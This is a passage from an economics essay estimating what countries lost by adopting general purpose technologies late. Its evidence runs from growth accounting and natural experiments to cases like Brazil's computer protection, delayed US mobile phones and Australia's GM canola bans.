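In an earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) estimated that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 points in the 1920s. Of the 0.98 points, 0.7 were *spillovers*, productivity gains beyond what the owners of the electrical equipment earned from it. These came largely from redesigning factories around electric motors. The spillover estimate comes from comparing manufacturing industries. Productivity growth increased more in those where machines with their own motors were more common.

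Later research found a much smaller effect. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) repeated the comparison with more industries and a better measure of workers' education. It estimated that electricity added 0.23 points a year to total factor productivity growth in the 1920s, including 0.16 points from spillovers. Giving workers more electrical equipment added about another 0.23 points, according to Crafts's figures. The total is about 0.46 points a year, less than half of the original estimate.

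For computers and communications equipment, Crafts relied on work by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The revised figures in Crafts's 2003 paper imply that this equipment contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American output per hour in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. These figures cover private business outside farming, so the effect on the whole economy was somewhat smaller.

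The table applies the single-technology calculation to all three technologies. The calculation adds up the yearly contributions without compounding them and assumes the gains end in the last year shown.

| Technology | Total gain | Total loss from a five-year delay (share of one year's output) | Peak gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1910 | 21% | 105% | 1.9% |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1929 (Crafts) | 17% | 84% | 4.9% |
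| Electricity, US, 1899–1929 (with the lower estimate for the 1920s) | 12% | 58% | 2.3% |
| Computers and communications, US, 1974–2001 | 27% | 133% | 9.0% |

The total losses for electricity and computers are probably underestimated, because both technologies kept adding to growth after the last year shown. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) found that information technology still contributed significantly to growth after 2004, though less than in the previous decade.

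The peak gap for computers is less certain than it looks. *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity*, a post on the Conversable Economist blog (2025), quotes an estimate that information and communications technology added as much as 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth in the decade from the mid-1990s. At that rate, a five-year delay would have meant a peak gap of up to 5 to 7.5 per cent, before counting the effect of extra equipment. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality improvements, but nobody has done this for steam engines. Crafts calculates that the adjustment adds a little less than 0.2 percentage points a year to the figures for computers, or up to 1 percentage point to the peak gap.

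A more basic problem is that growth accounting measures a technology's full contribution, but a late country loses only the difference between that technology and the next best option, so the losses in the table may be too high. Without new steam engines, British mill owners would have built more water wheels or kept their old engines, and invested the money they saved elsewhere. Crafts cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never invented his engine. The growth-accounting figures for 1760–1800 add up to about 0.4 per cent for steam as a whole.

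These estimates could be too low because they may miss spillovers. The steam figures include none, although better engines after 1850 probably helped factories grow larger and cluster in cities, and steamships allowed countries to specialise more. Crafts (2001) considers an extreme case in which steam caused all the productivity growth in the cotton, wool and iron industries between 1780 and 1860. This would add 0.22 percentage points a year to steam's contribution, and so add 1.1 percentage points to the income gap for a country five years late. Even then, adopting steam late would have cost a country much less at steam's peak than adopting computers late.

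A country could also be late with several major technologies at once. Bakker and colleagues estimate that four groups of inventions (electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment) together added 1.05 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth between 1929 and 1941. This estimate uses their broadest definition, which includes spillovers and all productivity growth in shops and wholesalers. A country five years late with all four would have been about 5 per cent behind, again before counting extra equipment.

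Comin and Hobijn's formula gives an income loss of 9.5 per cent for a country that adopts every technology five years late. The loss from adopting computers late came closest to that figure, because computers accounted for 1.79 of the 2.43 percentage points of annual growth in American output per hour between 1996 and 2001. Being late with a technology that produces most of an economy's growth costs nearly as much per year as being late with every technology, but only while the boom lasts.

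## Did delay cause the loss?

Delay has caused losses, but the correlation between lateness and income is an unreliable measure of their size. Poor, badly governed and war-torn countries adopt technologies late, and they would probably be poorer than others even if they had adopted every technology on time. Economists have therefore looked for places that got a technology early or late partly by accident. Early access raised incomes substantially in some of these places, but in others the gains were small or faded after a few decades, and a few ended up worse off.

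### Why late countries are also poor

Adopting electricity late makes a country poorer because its factories are less productive. But poverty also delays adoption, because a poor country has less capital to build power stations and fewer customers who can pay for the power. A third factor, such as a civil war, can also cause both. The war stops the building of power lines and ruins farms, so the country ends up late and poor even if the missing power lines did little of the damage.

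The estimate that adoption lags account for at least a quarter of income differences does not separate these explanations. To infer arrival dates from a technology's use, Comin and Hobijn assume that a country's income affects its use of any single technology, but not the reverse. They consider this reasonable because their 15 technologies are only a few of the many that drive an economy. They then use a formula that calculates income from the lags, so neither step tests whether the lags caused the income differences.

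Their model also rules out the most obvious way that poverty could delay adoption. The cost of introducing a new machine rises with the size of the market, just as the expected profits do, so firms don't introduce it any sooner in a richer market. Only *barriers* to adoption, meaning anything that makes adoption more expensive in one country than in another, lengthen the lag. Bad government is a likely barrier, and it also lowers income in ways unrelated to new machines. Countries with long lags would therefore tend to be poor even if the lags were harmless.

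If countries adopted a technology at randomly chosen dates, the late adopters would be no worse governed than the early ones, and any later difference in income would be due to the delay. Economists can't run that experiment, so they use *natural experiments*, in which something unrelated to a place's prospects, such as the wind or a distant war, affected when it got a technology or how much of it.

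### What early access was worth

India's railways provide some of the clearest evidence that access raises income. Before the railways, bullocks carried most goods and travelled at most 30 km a day, while trains could cover 600 km. Donaldson (2018), in *Railroads of the Raj*, compared farm income in 192 districts before and after each one got a railway, using annual records from 1870 to 1930. A railway raised a district's real farm income by about 16 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 7 to 26 per cent. That is a large effect for an economy whose real farm income grew by only about 35 per cent over the whole period.

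Military needs usually outweighed economic ones when the British chose where to build lines, but they might still have favored places where they expected farming to prosper anyway. To test this, Donaldson examined more than 40,000 km of lines that officials planned but never built. Some were part of a 30-year plan by the viceroy, John Lawrence, which his successor cancelled in 1869 because of the expense. If officials had been good at picking districts that were about to grow, incomes should have risen along the unbuilt lines too, but Donaldson found no such rise.

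If the 16 per cent gain Donaldson found came at once and lasted, a district that got its railway five years late lost about 80 per cent of one year's farm income. The growth-accounting estimates for a five-year delay in steam, electricity or computers ranged from 58 to 133 per cent of a year's output, so two very different methods give losses of similar size. His figure covers only farming, which was about two thirds of the Indian economy, and measures income per acre rather than per person.

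A technology can also benefit people without raising their measured income. Fewer than 10 per cent of American farms had electricity in 1930, and nearly all had it by 1960. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) studies 2,162 rural counties over this period. Power companies opened more than 600 large plants, and farms near a plant were more likely to get electricity. The companies chose sites that had cheap fuel and cooling water and from which they could supply cities. Rural customers used less than 10 per cent of a typical plant's output, so their needs had little influence on where plants were built.

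Incomes did not rise significantly in the short run in counties where a new power plant opened closer by. But farmland and houses there rose in value, which implies that people would pay more to live and farm where they could get electricity. Lewis and Severnini estimate from these prices that a typical farm would have been willing to pay 24 per cent of its annual income for electricity. About 60 per cent of the benefit came from better living conditions, such as pumped water and washing machines, which income statistics largely leave out.

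The 24 per cent figure is a bold extrapolation. Being ten miles nearer to a plant raised the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point and land values by about half a per cent. The calculation scales up these small changes to estimate the effect of going from no electricity to having it, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### How long a head start lasts

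American counties that got electricity early were still benefiting from their head start long after the late counties had electricity too. Lewis and Severnini compared counties whose distance to the nearest power plant fell mainly in the 1930s with similar counties where it fell mainly in the 1940s and 1950s. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1930, and both had electricity by 1960. By 2000, the early group had 15 per cent more people and 18 per cent more jobs. House and land values were 10 to 12 per cent higher by 1990, and pay in shops and factories had risen modestly.

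A delay of a decade or two therefore still affected where Americans lived 40 years after it ended. Near cities, early electricity seems to have helped determine which rural areas became suburbs. Once people had moved to those areas, others followed, even after the other rural areas had electricity too.

A head start in French cotton spinning lasted for most of the nineteenth century, but its effect on income did not last as long. Britain mechanised first. In 1790 it had about 18,000 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, while France had about 900. During the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15, France tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Traders sent them along longer routes instead, which made British yarn much more expensive to bring into northern France but had less effect in the south. This unintentionally protected northern spinners from British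 competition.

In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) found that the better-protected regions installed more spinning machines. According to Juhász's 2015 draft, each extra spindle that protection gave a region in 1812 led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Firms in regions with more spinning also produced more per worker 30 years later. But these regions' lead in industrial output per head was visible in 1860 and not afterwards. An early start can keep an industry in a region for generations without making the region richer for as long.

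Juhász warns against applying the result directly to the present. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), she said that multinational firms now move technology and people between countries much more easily, so late countries may reach the frontier faster. She also said that the case for protecting a new industry applies only to countries behind the frontier, since firms at the frontier have already had the chance to learn.

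In France, the long-run effect of steam engines on income may even have been negative. The country's first commercially successful engine started work in 1732 at Fresnes-sur-Escaut, in the far north, and the technology spread outwards from there. Franck and Galor (2018), in *Flowers of Evil?*, used each department's (administrative district's) distance from Fresnes, together with unusual temperatures that affected farm profits, to isolate differences in steam power that did not result from local prosperity. They estimate how much a 1 per cent increase in steam power in 1860–65 changed income per person at later dates. The table converts their estimates into the effect of doubling steam power.

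| Year | Effect on income per person of twice as much steam power in 1860–65 |
|---|---|
| 1860 | +7% |
| 1901 | +17% |
| 1930 | +7% |
| 2001–05 | −4% |

Franck and Galor attribute the reversal to skills. Departments with many steam engines specialised in industries whose workers needed little education, and families there came to expect less schooling for their children. When better-paid work began to require more education, these departments were poorly prepared.

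Departments with more early steam power are richer today, but the correction for causation reverses the result and implies that early steam power made them poorer in the long run. The correction assumes that distance from Fresnes affected incomes only through steam engines. Franck and Galor support this assumption by showing that distance was unrelated to development before industrialisation, and they adjust for climate, location and distance from Paris. But much else happened to northern France in the following 140 years, so the gains up to 1930 are easier to believe than the later loss.

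### Where early access brought little

Rwanda has had one of the world's largest programmes to extend an electricity grid, and its early results are disappointing. Masselus and colleagues (2024) returned to households and businesses about ten years after they were connected. Households used as little electricity in 2022 as in 2013, mostly for lighting and charging phones. Only 23 per cent owned any appliance other than a lamp, phone or radio, usually a television. Most businesses had got a connection, but there was no sign that many new businesses had opened.

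Ten years may be too short a test. According to *Adoption of electricity in rural Rwanda 10 years after connection*, a later version of the same research, earlier African studies usually looked at the effects after two or three years, and most of the few longer studies from the United States, Asia and Latin America found large effects. Reorganising work takes time, as it did with electric motors. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) found that French cotton spinners had to learn by trial and error how to organise mechanised production.

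Rwandan households had barely begun to use electricity for anything that could raise their output. American farm families in the 1930s, by contrast, could borrow cheaply through federal programmes to wire their homes and buy appliances. Lewis and Severnini suggest that a lack of credit may explain why rural electrification has achieved less in poor countries. If so, a Rwandan village connected ten years later would have lost some evening light and convenience but little income.

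Steamships appear to have done harm in many of the countries they reached. Sailing ships had to follow the winds, so a round trip from Lisbon to Cape Verde took about as long as one to Salvador in Brazil, even though Salvador is much farther away. By steamship, the trip to Cape Verde took half as long as the trip to Salvador. Steam therefore cut shipping times more for some countries than for others, depending on the winds. *The Wind of Change* (Pascali 2014) used these differences to estimate how trade affected development between 1850 and 1900. It estimates that the steamship caused about half of the growth in world trade over that period.

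More trade made the average country poorer, at least at first. In *Globalisation and economic development* (2017), a summary of the final paper, Pascali reports that income per head and the share of people living in cities both fell on average across 36 countries. The exceptions were countries where laws and institutions limited the ruler's power. In the 2014 version, doubling trade raised urbanisation by 11 to 17 per cent in these countries and lowered it by about 15 per cent in autocracies. Pascali argues that investors in manufacturing need reliable contracts, so countries with weak institutions specialised in farm goods and raw materials.

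The study measures how much steam shipping exposed a country to trade, not when the country acquired steamships. Refusing to buy them might not have helped, because foreign steamships would still have stopped at its ports. The income results are less certain than the trade results, since the 2014 version had income data for only about a third of its countries.

In the published version of his paper, Pascali concludes that trade was the main reason rich and poor countries diverged between 1850 and 1900. Comin and Mestieri's simulation attributes part of the same divergence to poor countries adopting technology late and using it less. But the simulation understated Western growth in the nineteenth century, so it does not rule out Pascali's explanation.

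Pascali's results on institutions and the Rwandan evidence suggest another reason to distrust the correlation between lags and income. Countries that adopt late often lack the credit, skills or reliable laws that make a technology profitable, so they would have gained less than the leaders from adopting early. An estimate based on the leaders' gains will therefore overstate the late adopters' loss from delay. A rich, well-governed country already has most of these things, so it could lose more by delaying.

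### Europe and American computers

Poverty is unlikely to explain why a rich country adopts a technology late. The best-known comparison of rich countries is between western Europe and the United States after 1995. European output per hour had been catching up with the American level for decades, but in the mid-1990s American productivity growth sped up and European growth slowed. Both had computers, and European firms could buy the same machines and software as American ones.

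The economists Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer examined this gap in 2008 using growth accounting. They found that Europe had invested less in information technology, had a smaller industry producing it, and had slower growth in total factor productivity. Services such as retailing and wholesaling accounted for much of the difference.

How much of the gap is due to Europe's weak use of computers depends mainly on why its total factor productivity grew more slowly. American retailers may have become more productive because they reorganised their supply chains around computers, in which case Europe's shortfall is partly the result of using computers badly. But planning rules that kept European shops small could have had the same effect, and growth accounting cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

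*Americans Do IT Better*, a 2012 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, tested the role of computers by comparing British workplaces owned by American multinationals with those owned by multinationals from other countries. The American-owned workplaces got more output from their information technology, especially in the industries behind the American boom. When an American company took over a British workplace, its computers became more productive, which did not happen after takeovers by other foreign companies. The researchers traced most of the advantage to how American firms managed people, including how readily they promoted good workers and dealt with bad ones.

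These workplaces were in the same country, under the same planning rules and with access to the same computers, so the timing of the technology's arrival cannot explain the difference between them. Europe's experience is therefore good evidence that a rich region can lose income by using a general purpose technology less effectively than the leader. It is weak evidence about the cost of getting the technology a few years late, and it suggests that earlier access alone would not have closed the gap.

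### Regional and national effects

Most of these natural experiments compare regions within a country, and a difference between regions can be much larger than the effect on the country as a whole. Suppose two counties have 10,000 people each, and one gets electricity first. If 700 people move there from the other county, it will have 10,700 people and the other will have 9,300. The early county then has 15 per cent more people, the same difference Lewis and Severnini found, but the country's population hasn't changed. If electricity had reached both counties late, neither would have lost people to the other.

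Some of the American result probably reflects relocation. Early electricity helped determine where suburbs grew, but Americans would have built suburbs somewhere anyway. Part of the growth in French cotton spinning may also be relocation, since some southern regions lost capacity as the industry grew in the north.

Comparisons between regions can also miss gains that all regions share. If electric refrigeration made food cheaper across the United States, families in counties that electrified late benefited too, and comparing those counties with early ones would not show this. A regional estimate can therefore understate the effect on the whole country as well as overstate it.

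Donaldson's estimate for India is probably the closest to a national effect. Few Indians moved between districts, so migration cannot explain much of the rise in farm income. A little over half of the rise came from better opportunities to trade, which let districts sell what they grew best and buy the rest more cheaply. Donaldson also estimates how much more it would have cost, nationally, to move the same goods without railways. The extra cost equals 11.2 per cent of farm income, which is somewhat below the estimated 16 per cent rise but within the margin of error.

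The French studies offer rougher checks. Franck and Galor found that neighbouring departments did not gain enough from early steam power to make up for the later losses in the departments that had it. Juhász found that France's exports of cotton goods grew substantially after the Napoleonic Wars, even relative to Britain's, and that other countries on the continent still had much smaller spinning industries in 1850. France as a whole therefore seems to have gained some spinning that it would not otherwise have had.

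When an industry moves from a late country to an early one, the late country loses even though the world may not. People move between countries much less readily than between counties, so a late country is unlikely to lose residents as the late American counties did, but it can still lose industries. Britain's early lead in mechanised spinning let it supply much of Europe, which took 86 per cent of its yarn exports. Continental countries lost spinning work, but their weavers gained cheaper yarn, so the net cost to those countries was smaller than the loss of spinning alone.

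## What did it cost countries that chose to wait?

Where economists have estimated the loss, countries whose governments held back a technology usually lost well under 1 per cent of national output a year. The three best-documented delays affected microcomputers in Brazil, mobile telephones in the United States and genetically modified (GM) canola in Australia. People in all three countries wanted the technology and could afford it, so poverty does not explain the delays.

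Brazil hoped to build its own computer industry, American regulators could not decide who should run the telephone networks, and Australian states feared losing export customers. None of these governments wanted to limit the technology for its own sake. All three delayed the use of technology that companies had already invented, so their cases are closer to a slowdown in deploying AI than to a slowdown in developing it.

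### Brazil's protected computer market

In 1977 Brazil's military government began to reserve the market for small computers for Brazilian firms. IBM and other foreign companies could still make mainframes there, but not microcomputers, now called personal computers. Brazilian firms copied American designs and sold them mainly to large companies and public bodies, which could not easily get away with buying smuggled machines. The policy lasted about 15 years. Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, promised to abolish it by the end of 1992 and quickly began to dismantle it.

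Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, estimated what the policy cost buyers. They used newspaper price lists for 513 Brazilian computer models from 1984 to 1992 to work out how much each feature, such as extra memory or a better processor, added to the price. This *hedonic* method let them compare the price of the same machine in Brazil and the United States. In 1984 the American price was about 53 per cent of the Brazilian one. Brazilian computers improved quickly, but they typically offered the value for money that American ones had offered three to five years earlier.

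The next step was to calculate the lost *consumer surplus*, which is the difference between the most that buyers would pay for something and what they actually pay. Let S be spending on legal microcomputers and k the proportion by which prices would have fallen if Brazil had allowed imports. Luzio and Greenstein assumed that a 1 per cent fall in price raises purchases by 1.5 per cent, a figure from American data. Their formula then works out as:

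loss = kS × (1 + 0.75k)

Brazilian buyers spent $746 million on computers in 1986. At the lower price, they would have saved 30.3 per cent of that, or about $226 million, and gained another $51 million in benefit from the extra computers they would have bought. The total was 0.1 per cent of Brazil's gross national product, the highest share in the five years from 1984 to 1988, when the average was about 0.05 per cent.

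Over those five years the loss came to a third of all spending on legal microcomputers. The published version of *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1995) gives a lower figure, nearly 20 per cent. The yearly estimates are rough because they use the official exchange rate, which the government froze for part of 1986.

Luzio and Greenstein regard their estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out what businesses could have done with better computers. The restrictions were especially costly for exporters such as car makers, who needed computer-controlled machine tools. But part of the buyers' loss went to Brazilian computer firms as profit, and many small buyers ignored the law. By one estimate, smuggled machines made up 65 per cent of the market by 1991.

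Growth accounting suggests a much larger cost. At the rate that computers and communications equipment were adding to American growth before 1990, a country five years behind would have been about 3.4 per cent poorer. But that figure includes mainframes and telephone equipment, and it compares having the technology with having nothing in its place. Brazilians had computers, but older and more expensive ones. They also spent less than 0.3 per cent of national output on them in 1986. And the policy ended before the American computer boom of the late 1990s, when the same lag would have cost far more.

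Some researchers judge the policy more kindly. Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* credits it with building Brazilian technical skills and limiting foreign firms' influence for over a decade. Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* called Brazil one of the world's major makers of microcomputers. But *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil* (Batista, 2010) judges by exports and treats electronics as a good example of why the country's industrial policies have such a bad reputation.

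Buyers began to recover before the barriers had fully come down. Many postponed buying Brazilian machines because they expected imports, so the firms cut prices and dropped their least efficient models. Quality-adjusted prices in dollars had been falling by 4.6 per cent a quarter, and after 1990 they fell by 15 per cent a quarter. In local currency, after inflation, the change was smaller, from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. The gap with the United States narrowed from over five years to about four. The computer firms did not recover. Many of their engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed mostly became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies.

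### Late mobile telephones in the United States

AT&T's Bell Labs invented the cellular telephone, and the technology was ready for use by the early 1970s. But Americans could not buy the service until late 1983, after it was already available in Japan and Scandinavia. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls radio frequencies, had spent years deciding whether AT&T, its competitors or both should run the networks. It finally settled on two companies in each city.

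Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, puts the delay at seven to ten years. To estimate its cost, Hausman first measured how much people valued mobile service once they had it, using prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest metropolitan areas in 1989–93. A 10 per cent rise in price reduced the number of subscribers by only about 5 per cent, so many of them would have paid much more than they did. If the demand curve is a straight line, the consumer surplus is a triangle with an area of:

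surplus = yearly spending ÷ (2 × 0.51)

Here 0.51 is the percentage fall in subscribers when the price rises by 1 per cent. Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on mobile service by 1996, so the surplus was also about $24 billion. Hausman estimated a surplus of about $50 billion using a curved demand line, which allows for some users who would pay very high prices.

Hausman then imagined that the service had started ten years earlier. By 1983 it would have been about as old as the real service was in 1994, so the 1994 market gives an idea of what Americans were missing. If more primitive electronics had made calls 50 per cent more expensive, the loss in 1983 would have been $33.5 billion in 1994 prices, or about 0.7 per cent of American output that year. If demand had also been only half as large, the loss would have been $16.7 billion, or about 0.3 per cent of output.

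The loss would have been much smaller in the 1970s, when the service would have had few customers. Hausman estimates that the whole delay cost close to $100 billion, and cites an earlier estimate of about $85 billion by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley. Each total is about 1.4 per cent of annual American output in the early 1990s.

Two economists who commented on Hausman's paper accepted that the loss was large but questioned the details. Ariel Pakes distrusted the estimate based on a curved demand curve, because it depends on what people would do at prices nobody had ever charged. He found the straight-line estimate believable, since the keenest business users would surely have paid $100 a month. Gregory Rosston, who worked at the FCC, pointed out that handsets cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so an earlier service would have been well over 50 per cent more expensive. He also noted that the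 FCC's 1974–75 plan would have created a single monopoly operator, whereas two operators competed after the delay. The true loss was therefore probably near the bottom of Hausman's range, or below it.

Americans adopted mobile phones quickly once they could. AT&T had predicted about a million subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. People in 28 other countries still used mobile phones more intensively in 2000, but the long delay may have contributed little to that gap, since Americans also had good fixed lines and often paid to receive calls. Americans could not recover the years of mobile phone use they lost to the delay.

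### Australian bans on genetically modified canola

The main GM variety of canola, an oilseed crop, tolerates a common weedkiller, so farmers can spray their fields without harming it. Australia's national regulator approved GM canola in 2003, but the states that grew most of the crop banned it because some export customers avoided GM food. New South Wales and Victoria kept their bans until 2008 and Western Australia until 2010. South Australia lifted its ban in 2020, according to *Genetic Modification for Agriculture*.

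*Comparing the Adoption of Genetically Modified Canola in Canada and Australia* (Biden, 2016) estimates what the bans cost farmers between 2004 and 2014. It assumes that without the bans, adoption would have followed an S-shaped curve based on Canada's experience. In a summary for the Genetic Literacy Project, Biden writes that GM varieties could have covered 59 per cent of Australia's canola land by 2014, compared with an actual share of 19 per cent. The yearly shortfalls add up to 4.6 million hectares.

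The cost of the bans depends on how much more a farmer earns from a hectare of GM canola than from other varieties, which Biden measured in two ways. Based on yields, seed prices and weed control costs, GM canola earned A$106 a hectare more, so the bans cost farmers A$486 million, or 4.6 per cent of their margins (revenue minus the main variable costs). But based on the margins farmers reported, it earned A$41 a hectare less, so the bans saved them A$189 million.

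Biden prefers the calculated figure because so few farmers reported margins that a single one could distort the average. In Western Australia in 2011, one grower whose crop almost completely failed accounted for 70 per cent of the GM land in the sample. Biden, Stuart Smyth and David Hudson reported the A$486 million loss in a 2018 journal article. The loss averages A$44 million a year, or about 0.004 per cent of Australia's national output.

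Even that is probably too high. Biden assumed that GM and non-GM canola sold for the same price, but *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium* (Anderson, 2019) found that non-GM canola earned about A$32 a tonne more in Western Australia. Allowing for this removes nearly half of the calculated advantage. Farmers also switched to GM canola more slowly than Biden's curve implies. Years after the bans ended, GM varieties covered only about 10 per cent of canola land in New South Wales and Victoria, and 30 per cent in Western Australia. The bans may have contributed to this by encouraging breeders to develop good non-GM varieties.

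Anderson, who was advising the South Australian government, assumed that farmers there would have switched 10 per cent of their canola land to genetically modified varieties. On that basis, the state's ban cost them between A$11 million and A$33 million from 2004 to 2018, depending on the yields assumed. The annual cost was between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent of the value of the state's canola crop.

Farmers choose their seed every season, so once a ban ended they could catch up almost immediately if they wanted to. The effect on research may have lasted longer. Anderson found that the South Australian ban had discouraged public and private crop research, because new GM varieties would have had no local market.

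Waiting also let Australian farmers earn more by selling non-GM canola to customers who preferred it, mainly in Europe, because their competitors in Canada had moved almost entirely to GM canola. In other cases, waiting benefits competitors. *Impacts of accelerating agricultural R&D transfer on global food security*, a modelling study, projects that slow adoption of GM crops in rich countries will cost the European Union $158 billion between 2020 and 2030, a little under 0.1 per cent of its output each year. It projects that Brazil, which already exports GM crops, will gain.

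### Comparing the costs

The table puts the three national estimates side by side.

| Technology | Delay | Yearly loss | Compared with the sector | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcomputers, Brazil | 3–5 years behind | $68–277 million (1984–88) | 20–33% of spending on legal machines | 0.02–0.10% |
| Mobile telephones, US | 7–10 years | $17–34 billion (in 1983) | About 100–200% of spending on the service in the 1990s | 0.3–0.7% |
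| GM canola, Australia | 5–7 years in most growing states | Between a gain of A$17 million and a loss of A$44 million | Between a gain of 2.3% and a loss of 4.6% of growers' margins | Under 0.01% |

The American delay cost the most partly because mobile phones had no close substitute. Brazilians could buy a worse computer and Australians could plant a different variety of canola, but hardly any American could make a call while walking down the street. Hausman points out that keeping a product off the market harms buyers far more than raising its price, because they lose the whole surplus.

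The last column compares the losses with the size of the economy, but it does not show how far national income fell. Suppose someone would pay up to $100 a month for a mobile phone that costs $50. National income includes the $50 spent but not the other $50 of benefit. If the government bans the phone, the person spends the money on something else, so national income may hardly change even though the person is $50 a month worse off. Much of the American loss was probably of this kind.

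National income does include the gains from business purchases, because a firm that pays less for its computers, or a plumber who can take calls between jobs, produces more at the same cost. Most of Brazil's legal buyers were large firms and public bodies, so a larger part of the Brazilian loss would have been real income.

Official statistics can miss even benefits they are supposed to measure. The American consumer price index showed telephone prices rising by 1.02 per cent a year between 1988 and 1996. Hausman included mobile phones and voice mail, and calculated that prices fell by 1.35 per cent a year. But telephone service made up only 1.7 per cent of the index, so the correction adds 0.04 percentage points a year to the growth of consumers' real spending.

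Consumer surplus also leaves out the profits that producers would have made and the inventions that firms never attempt because they expect regulators to delay them. Pakes raised both points about Hausman's estimate. For a general purpose technology, the missing inventions could be the largest part of the loss, since most of the gains come from what users build around it.

Some studies include benefits that buyers' savings and national income don't capture. *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* counts the value of reducing child malnutrition as well as the gains to consumers and farmers. It estimates that a one-year delay in approving an improved cooking banana costs Ugandan consumers $35 million, and a ten-year delay $293 million. The longer delay costs about eight times as much, rather than ten, because the study gives later losses less weight.

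Economists have to estimate the cost of an ongoing delay from forecasts. In 2023 the FCC was holding back radio licences that T-Mobile had won at auction. The Brattle Group's *New Brattle Report Quantifies Costs and Detrimental Impact of Delayed Spectrum Deployment* valued the licences' benefits at $42 billion and the cost of delay at $700–750 million every three months. That equals interest of about 7 per cent a year on the $42 billion, so the cost is essentially that of getting the same benefits later. Brattle, a consultancy, wrote the report for T-Mobile, according to Dano's trade-press article *T-Mobile* (2023).

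### Printing, road vehicles and electric light

Older restrictions are better known, but nobody has measured their costs as carefully. The most famous is the Ottoman Empire's supposed ban on printing. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II forbade it in 1485 and his successor renewed the ban in 1515. Ibrahim Müteferrika's press, the first run by a Muslim to print in Ottoman Turkish, received its licence only in 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg.

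Historians disagree about whether the ban existed. Kathryn Schwartz argues in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the evidence is weak, because it comes mainly from European writers and no decree survives. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. In a 2012 paper, Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin accept that the sultans restricted printing in Arabic script. They argue that printed books would have weakened the religious authorities the sultans relied on for legitimacy.

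The effects are just as uncertain. Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that European cities with early presses grew about 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without them, which suggests that the Ottomans missed something valuable. But cities can grow by drawing people and trade from their neighbours, so the gain to a whole country may have been smaller. Ottoman demand for printed books also seems to have been weak. Müteferrika printed only 17 titles, many copies were still unsold when he died, and the press then stood mostly idle for decades. If few people wanted to buy printed books, allowing printing earlier would have changed little.

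Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam-powered vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878 and freed light vehicles from most of the restrictions in 1896. German engineers did not build the first practical petrol cars until 1885–86, so the law held cars back for about ten years, when they were still expensive and unreliable. British manufacturers started behind the French and still made fewer cars in 1913, but by then Britain had more motor vehicles on the road than either France or Germany. The law may have harmed steam carriages more, but railways already carried most of the traffic those carriages might have won.

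The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 allowed local authorities to buy out a private electricity company after 21 years, paying only the value of its equipment. Investors complained that this left them too little time to earn a profit, and in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years. The Act probably discouraged some investment, but shares in electric lighting companies had started to collapse before it passed, and British towns already had cheap gas light. The Act also cannot explain much of Britain's low electricity use in the 1920s, because Parliament had removed its harshest terms almost 40 years earlier.

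### Supersonic flight and nuclear power

Some restrictions cost little because the technology was worth little at the time. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, mainly because of the noise. British Airways and Air France could still fly Concorde at supersonic speeds over the ocean, and did so from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Britain and France, which developed the aircraft, arguably lost more than the countries that held back. The economist David Henderson calculated in *Two British Errors* (1977) that Concorde had cost Britain far more than it was worth. President Trump ordered an end to the American ban in 2025, but the ban may still prove to have been costly if it delayed cheaper and quieter aircraft.

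The cost of restricting nuclear power is much more disputed. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear plants would supply over half of American electricity by 2000. Their share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

Critics of regulation say that safety rules kept changing, often while nuclear plants were under construction, which made the plants slower and more expensive to build. Peter Lang argued in 2017 that nuclear power would now cost about a tenth as much if its costs had kept falling as they did in the early years. Burning less coal and gas would also have meant fewer deaths from air pollution. Germany's decision to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 provides more direct evidence. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of German output.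 Over 70 per cent of this cost came from deaths caused by additional air pollution, which are not counted in national income.

Others doubt that regulation was the main obstacle. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Arnulf Grubler showed in 2010 that construction costs also rose in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power. This makes it hard to believe that American costs would have fallen by nine tenths under lighter rules. A 2020 study led by Philip Eash-Gates attributed part of the American increase to safety requirements and part to falling productivity on building sites.

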